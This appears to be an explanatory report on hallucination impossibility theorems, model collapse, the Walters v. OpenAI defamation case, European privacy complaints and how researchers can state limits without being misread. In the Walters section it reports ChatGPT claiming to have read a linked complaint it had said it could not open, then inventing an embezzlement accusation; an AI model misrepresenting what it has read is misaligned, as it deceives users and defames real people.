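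Newer theory focuses on where training data come from rather than whether they are synthetic. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if unstable sources feed into its data, directly or through other models, but it can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that produced them is stable. Developers now generate synthetic training data on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a tool for doing so and cites a guide to generating "trillions of the finest tokens".

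Models released since the Nature paper show no general collapse. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy at recognising AI prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Average accuracy doesn't measure whether models are losing rare knowledge. Desai and colleagues also cite several 2026 studies that found AI writing becoming more uniform, though the cause could be post-training rather than AI text in the training data.

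The two fears in this section partly conflict. If AI text had the same distribution as human text, no detector could work, but training on it would do no more harm than training on human text. If AI text is clearly different, developers can filter much of it out, which *Context Collapse* lists among the remedies for collapse. Rare cases are the exception. If a model never mentions the disease but otherwise writes exactly as people do, its text has a TV of only 0.001 from human text. No detector could pick out its documents one at a time, yet a later model trained only on them would never learn that the disease exists.

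## What may courts, regulators and companies conclude from an impossibility theorem?

A theorem can show a court or regulator that a promise of perfection is false or that two requirements conflict, but not that a product is too dangerous to use or that its developer took enough care. Those judgments depend on how often the product errs, how much harm the errors do and what preventing them would cost. The theorems about hallucination don't provide these figures for any product on sale.

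Some lawyers have argued that because nobody can eliminate hallucinations, chatbots shouldn't do certain serious work at all. Others have used the same premise to argue that developers aren't to blame when chatbots get things wrong.

### The word and the theorem

Legal and policy documents seem to mention hallucination far more often than any theorem about it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues note in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) that US Chief Justice John Roberts named hallucinations as a risk in his 2023 report on the judiciary. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, because lawyers had been submitting briefs that cited invented cases. According to the press release for the International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, hallucinations "have become less common" (AAP, *2026 International AI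 Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

Where a theorem does appear, it may be only in a footnote. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, told a Georgia court that many computer scientists consider hallucinations an inherent feature of generative AI. They cited the diagonal proof by Xu and colleagues and a 2023 paper that concluded only that hallucinations "may be" intrinsic to GPT models.

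Magesh and colleagues cite Kalai and Vempala for the claim that hallucinations must occur "at a certain rate" in calibrated models, whatever their architecture, size or data quality. They include the calibration condition, which most retellings drop, but omit the restriction to arbitrary facts that appear only once in the training data. The theorem also has little bearing on the products they tested, which look up legal documents before answering.

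### Walters v. OpenAI

The Georgia case began in May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and gave it a link instead. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open documents on the internet, but later claimed to have read this one. It described a complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation.

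The accusation was invented. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and had known Walters for years, established within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

OpenAI's expert witness, Christopher Jules White, said it was "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" a model might make such an error, and that no company had fully eliminated them. OpenAI relied on this testimony, court decisions and statutes; it cited no theorem and did not need one. A court learns more about what a careful company could have done in 2023 from an account of the industry's methods than from a proof about every computable model.

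On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, 2025). She gave three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Second, as a public figure, Walters had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was probably false, and he hadn't shown even negligence. Third, he had conceded that the output did him no harm.

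The inevitability of hallucination mattered to the court's second reason. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason answered, in a passage quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that such a rule would make a developer liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". That would be strict liability, whereas negligence requires fault.

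Cason therefore rejected the idea that releasing an imperfect model is negligent in itself, but she didn't rule that a developer can't be at fault for errors nobody can eliminate. She went on to examine OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, which would have been irrelevant if inevitability were a complete defence. White had called those efforts "industry-leading", and Walters offered no evidence against him.

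A better-prepared plaintiff could make this a harder test. Goldman considers the case so weak that it reveals little about when developers might be liable, and he points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. A more positive commentary published by AEI, an American think tank, argues that the ruling gives every developer a reason to reduce falsehoods. That is true if courts look closely at the evidence of those efforts.

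### Why unavoidable errors can still be somebody's fault

The argument that developers aren't to blame confuses the claim that some errors are bound to happen with the claim that a particular error was bound to happen. A hospital can't prevent every infection, but a patient can still sue if the surgeon didn't wash his hands. Even if a theorem established that a commercial chatbot must make some errors, a lawsuit would be about whether the particular error was unavoidable.

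The error about Walters looks avoidable. ChatGPT had already responded correctly that it couldn't open the link, and it could have done so again. Neither the diagonal proof nor the statistical lower bound requires a model to describe a document it hasn't seen.

Musser and colleagues, who supported neither side, agreed that a general risk of hallucination shouldn't count as negligence, since that would make it negligent to release any language model. But they suggested that a plaintiff could show fault by identifying a reasonable alternative design that was technically feasible and marketable when the developer built the product. For example, a developer might be at fault for leaving out a safeguard that all its competitors use. It might also be at fault for supervising a model badly after release, as an employer can be for supervising an employee badly.

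A formula from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, makes the missing quantities explicit. A party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L.

Courts rarely do the arithmetic, but an example shows why the rate matters. Suppose that one answer in a million contains a falsehood that does $50,000 of damage, which averages 5 cents per answer. A check that costs 1 cent per answer and stops half of these falsehoods prevents 2.5 cents of harm per answer, so leaving it out looks negligent. If the rate is only one in 100 million, the same check prevents 0.025 cents of harm per answer, and leaving it out looks reasonable. The diagonal theorem holds in both cases and shows at most that the probability of such a falsehood isn't zero.

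The available precautions also change. A future plaintiff could offer the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 as the alternative design. A court would then have to decide whether preventing errors justified losing some correct answers and using more computation. Evidence that OpenAI took reasonable care with a 2023 model wouldn't settle that question.

### What should a warning tell people?

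Cason also gave weight to OpenAI's warnings. OpenAI told Riehl in a line under the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". A user can learn from this that errors occur, but not how often.

Musser and colleagues argued that such warnings shouldn't decide a case by themselves, because every developer could then escape liability by displaying one. They noted that OpenAI was meanwhile advertising GPT-4's "greater accuracy". They also quoted the law professor Eugene Volokh, who observed that a newspaper can't protect itself from libel suits with a front-page notice that it sometimes publishes inaccurate information.

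Better models may further weaken the defence that a reasonable user wouldn't take a chatbot's output as fact. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects people to rely on chatbots more as they improve, whatever the disclaimers. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, raises a related concern that lawyers may trust a model's text because it is fluent and plausible.

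In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) argue that hallucinations are inevitable and sometimes desirable, and that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for them, as it does for some human mistakes. In return, developers would have to warn users about both the risk and the prevalence of hallucinations, and keep search records for a limited time so that plaintiffs could prove harm.

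This is a more careful use of inevitability than claiming that developers are blameless, and it doesn't require a theorem. Defamation law leaves room for human error because careful people sometimes make mistakes and fear of lawsuits can silence them, not because anyone has proved that journalists must err. The duty to warn about how common errors are would also require measuring them. A single figure could mislead, so a useful warning would give error rates for different kinds of question.

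### The complaints under European law

The Austrian privacy group noyb, by contrast, complained to Austria's data protection authority in April 2024 that ChatGPT produced inaccurate personal information. AI News' *OpenAI faces complaint over fictional outputs* (2024) quotes noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf as saying that companies were "currently unable" to make chatbots comply with EU law when processing data about individuals. She argued that a system that can't produce accurate and transparent results shouldn't be used for such data.

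A second complaint was filed in Norway in March 2025, after ChatGPT answered a user with the false claim that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune its model "to eliminate inaccurate results". noyb's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli said that a disclaimer doesn't excuse the problem, according to Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*.

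The Norwegian complaint rests on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data must be accurate, and whoever processes the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccuracies. Deciding what is reasonable raises the same questions about harm and available remedies.

Under this rule, a theorem wouldn't settle the dispute for either side. OpenAI couldn't use one to show that no reasonable step would stop ChatGPT from calling a particular man a murderer. Musser and colleagues cite a news report that certain names made ChatGPT stop responding. Blocking a name is crude and could affect other people who share it, but it shows that a developer can act on falsehoods about one person. Likewise, noyb couldn't use a theorem about every possible question to show that chatbots can't be made accurate enough about individuals.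 De Graaf's statement includes the word "currently", so it is a claim about engineering in 2024, which better engineering could overturn. The request to fine-tune the model also makes sense only if training can help.

Both complaints have gone to the Irish regulator, which handles OpenAI because the company has its main European establishment in Ireland. Neither had led to a decision when noyb last updated its case pages. By November 2026, the Norwegian complaint had been pending for a year and eight months. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed the Austrian complaint as pending a year and seven months after filing.

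An Italian case hasn't settled the matter either. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### Does serious work require a system that never errs?

A general ban on language models in serious work, based on the inevitability of errors, would need two premises: that every language model errs and that serious work can't tolerate errors. The theorems don't establish the first for assistants that can decline to answer. The second would also rule out doctors, judges and accountants, because they make errors too. Even aviation regulators accept some risk of catastrophic failure, provided it is "extremely improbable", which they usually interpret as fewer than one failure per billion flight hours.

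Whether to use a tool depends on how it compares with the alternative, including how many of each one's errors somebody catches. Suppose a trainee lawyer gets 3 citations in 100 wrong and a research tool gets 5 wrong. If a supervisor checks the tool's work closely and finds 90% of its errors, but trusts the trainee and finds only half of his, she misses 0.5 wrong citations per 100 from the tool and 1.5 from the trainee. If the tool's errors are subtler and she finds only half of them, she misses 2.5, and the firm would do better with the trainee.

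A ban can still be the right decision. For example, if a tool often invents dosages and nobody has time to check them, a hospital should stop using it for dosages. The reason would be how frequent and severe the errors are, which the hospital can measure. That reason would no longer apply if a later version rarely made them.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Some companies have overclaimed in the opposite direction. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool Lexis+ AI. Casetext said its assistant CoCounsel does not "make up facts", and Thomson Reuters said it avoids hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Such tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer.

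Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three of these tools on more than 200 legal questions and reported the results in a version of their paper dated June 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused, didn't address the question or gave no proper citation. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and leaves out the incomplete answers.

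| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% | nearly half |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false answers about equally often, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate ones. Westlaw's high rate of false answers may partly reflect their length, since longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval seemed to help. Developers have since had more than two years to improve these products, so the figures don't describe current versions.

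LexisNexis's claim also depends on what "hallucination-free" covers. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited a real court decision, but that decision had struck the law down. The answer could satisfy a promise that every citation links to a real document and still badly mislead a lawyer who relied on it.

The theorems about hallucination couldn't have refuted these advertisements, because a research tool can look up the law and decline to answer when it finds nothing. Casetext's claim included the option "not to answer at all". It took a test to show that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false answers, and how often.

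A regulator that suspected a company of exaggerating its product's accuracy would need similar evidence. In October 2026, Curi (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic that year. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026) lists safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI among the subjects. That list offers little guidance on how the agency would treat a claim like "hallucination-free".

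### What a theorem does settle

A theorem can refute a guarantee without testing if the guarantee covers everything the theorem covers. Suppose a company offers a government a scanner that will always report correctly whether any given program will ever delete a file. Rice's theorem rules this out, so an official can reject the offer without testing the scanner. If the scanner may also report "can't tell", the official would need to find out how often it does so on the programs the government uses.

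Theorems can also identify requirements that no supplier could meet. A city might ask for a risk score with equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values across groups whose base rates differ. The fairness theorem shows that no bidder can deliver this unless its score never flags anyone wrongly. The city has to decide which measures may differ and by how much, and it should do so openly, before a contractor decides for it.

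Finally, a theorem's assumptions can suggest what to change. The statistical lower bound concerns rarely mentioned facts, such as details about private individuals, and a developer can still have the model abstain or consult a reliable source. A regulator handling a complaint like the Norwegian one could require that a company's chatbot make no claims about a private person's criminal record without a source, rather than demand that the company eliminate all inaccurate results.

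The regulator could then test for compliance. If it asked the model about 3,000 randomly chosen private individuals and found no invented crimes, it could be 95% confident that the model invented crimes in less than about 0.1% of answers to such questions about such people. It might reasonably demand a much larger test for accusations of murder.

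## How can researchers state a limit so that it is not read as an error rate?

Researchers can put a theorem's conditions in the sentence that states the result, because journalists easily drop conditions that appear elsewhere. For example, in OpenAI's blog post of September 2025, Kalai and colleagues explicitly denied that hallucinations are inevitable, but two weeks later Computerworld reported that OpenAI had admitted they were. The denial is the second item in a list at the end of the post, while the lines Computerworld quoted come from the second paragraph.

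One case doesn't show that moving the denial would have changed the headline. Experiments with health news give better evidence about wording, though none of them involved a theorem.

### What happened when researchers edited press releases

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) describe their randomised trial of press releases. Nine British press offices sent them drafts about health research, and the researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups. The analysis included 312 drafts. For one group, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, for example by changing wine "increases" cancer risk to "may increase" if the study had found only a correlation. For another, they suggested adding a sentence about whether the study could establish a cause. A third group got both suggestions, and a control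 group got an irrelevant one, such as changing "beverage" to "drink". The press offices could reject any suggestion.

The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories. The table compares the stories first by the group the press release was in and then by what the release contained when it went out.

| Share of news stories with | Suggestion made / not made | Wording present / absent in the press release |
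|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
| A statement about whether the study showed a cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

Only the middle column comes from the random assignment, and within it only the difference in headlines was statistically significant. The differences in that column are small partly because most press offices were already writing carefully. Without a suggestion, 82% of the main claims in the press releases matched the evidence, and with one, 91% did. The differences in the last column are much larger, but they are correlational, and offices that choose careful wording may differ in other ways. Adams and colleagues reply that the link is at least easy to explain, since journalists read press releases.

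Even when a press release contained an explicit statement about causes, four news stories in five left it out. The improvement in headlines came from the group that got both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% to 52% in the other three groups. The trial was too small to test this combination properly, but the result is a reason to both word the main claim carefully and add an explicit statement.

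### Caution is the wrong message for a proof

In the first experiment in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019), people read nine short science stories, some of which ended with a caveat. One group of 83 rated how confident the researchers seemed, and another group of 81 rated how interesting the stories were. Caveats made the researchers seem much less confident, especially when the caveat gave a specific reason for caution, but didn't make the stories less interesting.

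A later experiment used caveats that made no sense. A story about testosterone and empathy, for instance, ended with the "caveat" that testosterone also increased activity in a part of the brain whose function scientists debate. These caveats still made the researchers seem less confident, so the opening words "One caveat" were apparently enough to produce the effect.

Researchers stating a theorem's limits have to narrow the claim itself by specifying which systems fail and on which inputs. A small health study deserves less confidence than a large one, but a correct proof doesn't become doubtful because it covers only base models. Someone who reads "one limitation is that the model must be calibrated" might doubt the mathematics while still believing that it applies to every chatbot. Hedges such as "may" have the same weakness, since "AI may always hallucinate" sounds less certain but still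 wrongly covers every AI system.

### Seven practices

1. Name the systems covered in the title. People repeat titles without the paper attached, and "base models" in the title of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* would have been harder to turn into "AI".
2. Put "on some inputs" in the main sentence. "Language models hallucinate" leaves readers to guess how often, and some will guess "usually".
3. State whether the theorem gives a rate and, if it does, calculate it for realistic numbers. Computerworld's readers had no easy way to tell that the measured rates in the article didn't follow from the theorem.
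4. Name the assumption whose failure voids the result. Readers can then check whether it holds for a particular product. If it is a conjecture, they also know which results to reconsider when somebody refutes it, as happened with 3SUM in October 2026.
5. State the matching positive result beside the negative one. "No program can check every program" sounds hopeless unless the next clause adds that engineers can prove things about particular programs.
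6. Avoid using an everyday word for a formal notion, or define it at once. Readers who think they already know the word won't look for a definition.
7. Say what does not follow, next to the claim. Researchers usually know which wrong conclusion people are likely to draw.

The sixth practice is harder than it looks, because a technical term in a title helps only readers who know the term. Kalai and Vempala put their main condition in the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but *Scientific American* then described calibration as something developers do to a model.

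*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) could cause a worse misunderstanding. The paper extends the game in which a learner tries to produce valid strings from examples. Its "rate" is the share of steps at which the learner errs, as the number of steps goes to infinity. For some collections of languages, the paper proves that an adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. A journalist could report this as "AI can hallucinate 100% of the time", although the theorem assumes that the adversary chooses the language and the examples to defeat the learner. Few people would mistake the rate for a test result if it were called the "long-run error share against an adversary", though that phrase is clumsier than "hallucination rate".

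The psychologist Chris Chambers, who helped lead the press release trial, recommends something like the seventh practice. In the British Neuroscience Association's interview *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), he advises researchers whose work invites misinterpretation to add a section headed "What this study does NOT show". He concedes that nobody has yet shown that this works. Where the section appears probably matters too. According to *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, the press officers interviewed cared whether a caveat was present but not necessarily where it appeared, while journalists doubt that the public reads whole articles.

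### Three claims rewritten

Xu and colleagues gave their paper the title *Hallucination is Inevitable*. The abstract announces that "it is impossible to eliminate hallucination in LLMs", in the real world as well as in the formal one. Readers have to reach the fourth section to learn about refusals, outside knowledge and problems within a model's abilities. The abstract could have included them under a title such as *Every Computable Language Model Fails to Match Some Computable Function*:

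> A ground-truth function assigns one correct reply to every possible prompt. We prove that for every language model trained only on pairs of prompts and correct replies, there is a computable ground-truth function that the model fails to match on infinitely many prompts, however long it trains. Any reply other than the one the function assigns counts as a mismatch, including "I don't know". We construct the function to contradict the model, so it need not agree with the correct answers to questions that people ask. For any single computable function, some program matches it on every prompt. Our theorem gives no error rate and does not show that models must err in ordinary use. It does not apply to models that get information about the function from other sources, such as databases, and it does not explain errors on problems that a model can compute. We also identify tasks that no model running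 in polynomial time can complete for large inputs, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For some of these tasks, the result assumes that P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

This version is about 190 words, as long as the original. It makes room by cutting the opening remarks about why hallucination matters, which most readers of such a paper already know.

The second claim is the singleton bound. In the Nature version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, "pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts". The terms that lower this figure are in the Methods section. A fuller version would be:

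Suppose a base model learns from 100 million questions and answers about birthdays, 20% of which concern someone whose birthday appears only once in the data. Assume birthdays follow no pattern and the model is calibrated, meaning here that δ = 0. Then, with at least 99% probability, the model will give a wrong date to at least about 18% of new questions from the same source. With fewer than about 330,000 training examples, the theorem gives no lower bound. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" about people who are not in its training data, which makes δ larger.

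The rewrite also corrects an ambiguity. "20% of birthday facts" sounds like a fifth of all people, but the theorem is about the share of training examples. If the data cover 1,000 people, of whom 200 appear once and 800 appear ten times each, the people who appear once are a fifth of the total but account for only 200 of the 8,200 examples. The figure to use in the formula is therefore about 2.4%.

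This version is several times as long as the original sentence. A writer with less room could say, "A calibrated base model will give wrong birthdays for some people missing from its training data." That leaves out the rate, but readers are unlikely to take it as a claim about every answer from every chatbot.

Sikka and Sikka made the third claim in *Hallucination Stations*. Their abstract states that beyond a certain complexity, language models can't carry out "computational and agentic tasks" or verify their accuracy. The exception for several models working together comes only in the discussion. A version that matches the proof would be:

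> To produce one token from an input of N tokens, a transformer performs about N²d operations, where d is the number of values that represent each token. Some yes-or-no problems require substantially more computation than this, so a transformer that must reply with a single token cannot answer them correctly for every input. We have not shown that any particular everyday task is among them. The limit does not apply to models that write intermediate steps, run code or work with other models, and we cannot infer from it what share of answers will be wrong.

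The claim no longer mentions agents because the proof never covered them. With this wording, a headline saying that agents are incapable of functional work would have had no basis.

### Corrections and better examples

Database engineers have dealt with an overread theorem for longer than AI researchers have. The CAP theorem concerns data stored on several connected computers. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, trace it to a trade-off that the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. CAP stands for three properties: consistency (everyone gets the same, latest data), availability (every request gets a response) and partition tolerance (the system keeps working when a network failure cuts it into parts that can't communicate).

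People condensed the theorem into "pick two of three" and used it to end arguments. According to the blog Marginally Interesting (2013), it had become an excuse for not discussing a database's design, as if an impossibility proof left nothing to discuss.

Brewer wrote in *CAP Twelve Years Later* (2012) that the "2 of 3" formula "was always misleading". A system can be both consistent and available while its network is intact. It has to choose between them only during a network failure, and it can choose differently for different operations, as a set of notes on the article, also titled *CAP Twelve Years Later*, explains. During a failure, an online ticket shop could keep accepting reviews and merge them later, but refuse to sell the last seat in case the other half of the system sells it too.

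This is a good correction because it tells engineers when the conflict arises and what they can do about it. But after twelve years of repetition, the slogan that a system can have only two of the three properties was hard to avoid, even in an article against it. The summary printed with Brewer's article still begins with that claim and qualifies it in the next sentence.

Suzuki and colleagues put both halves of their result in the title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and list the assumptions of their positive theorem in one place. But a careless writer could still quote only the title's first three words, and "can be made" suggests a practical method, which the proof doesn't provide.

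Kalai and colleagues took a different approach in Nature. Their new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, names a cause that developers can change, and it avoids overreading mainly by not mentioning the theorem. The abstract still contains the phrase "unavoidable errors", but the same sentence attributes them to pretraining and to facts without repeated support in the data, so a reader who quotes the phrase out of context has to cut that condition. The next sentence adds that later training aims to correct these errors.

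*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis that Dongxin Guo submitted to the University of Hong Kong in May 2026, turns sixteen impossibility results into design rules. Each one gives a boundary that an engineer can compute, the consequence of crossing it, and what to do instead. For example, Guo proves that no single score can diagnose the failures of systems that retrieve documents in several stages before answering. The corresponding rule is to use at least as many independent measures as there are stages, which an engineer can do without interpreting the word "impossible".

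Researchers could usefully try this format on other theorems. The diagonal proof about hallucination would leave the first two entries blank, since it doesn't identify which real prompts will fail or what the consequences will be. But the format doesn't prevent every overreading. In the abstract, Guo presents a proved ceiling on reasoning depth as the reason systems with tools outperform reasoning models such as o3 on a software benchmark. The ceiling may contribute, but the systems could differ in many other ways, and only an experiment could separate their effects.

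### Would anyone read the careful version?

In health news, there is little sign that careful wording reduces the attention research gets. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, 55% of press releases led to news coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested more careful claims, though the uncertainty allows for a fall to about 46%. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* reports that 63% of press releases with a caveat about causes got coverage, compared with 47% of those without, while a caveat about advice made no clear difference. These figures are correlations, and Bott and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found a small negative relationship.

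Bott and colleagues also set up a mock newsroom in which 29 journalism students chose which press releases deserved a story. Neither caveats nor words such as "may" in the headline affected their choices. When the students explained their decisions about press releases with caveats, only 17 of their reasons were about the caveat or the need for more research, and 306 were about other things, such as novelty or the size of the audience. Experienced journalists might choose differently.

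These results don't fully answer the worry, because narrowing a claim differs from hedging it. A hedged claim such as "Wine may increase cancer risk" is still about wine and cancer, but a narrower title such as *Every Computable Language Model Fails to Match Some Computable Function* is no longer obviously about chatbots, and would probably attract fewer readers than *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Many of the lost readers would have come for a claim that the paper doesn't prove. Still, a researcher who gives up that attention when others don't is at a disadvantage, so journals and conferences could help by requiring every abstract to state a theorem's scope.

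Brewer offers a better defence of slogans when he writes that "2 of 3" served its purpose of getting designers to consider a wider range of systems. A simple, slightly wrong statement can start useful work among experts who will later learn the details, but readers of a news story usually won't learn them.

Strong warnings may also protect people. McKissock, for example, used the claim that hallucinations are inevitable to urge students to check facts. But measured error rates support the same advice and show where checking matters most. A student who learns how often chatbots got voting logistics wrong in October 2026 knows to check a registration deadline, and can revise that judgement when the products change. Calling hallucinations inevitable gives no such guidance and might discourage people from looking for a more reliable tool.

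Careful researchers can't prevent every misreading, because someone other than the researcher or the reporter usually writes the headline. Computerworld, for example, ran a headline that its own source contradicted. Chambers thinks that scientists who exaggerate lose the right to blame journalists, but that journalists still deserve blame for repeating the exaggeration. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* criticises reporters for using stock phrases such as "this research has not been peer reviewed" instead of scientific caveats. That phrase would be especially unhelpful for a theorem, because peer review can confirm that a proof is correct even if the theorem doesn't apply to assistants.

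None of these experiments tested how people interpret "inevitable", "cannot" or a lower bound on an error rate, so the seven practices rest on past misreadings and on analogies with health news. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving one group the published abstract by Xu and colleagues and another group the rewritten one, then asking both how many of 100 ordinary questions the theorem implies a chatbot must get wrong. They could also ask journalists for headlines and language models for summaries. The theorem doesn't give a number, so anyone who answered "at least five" would have overread it.
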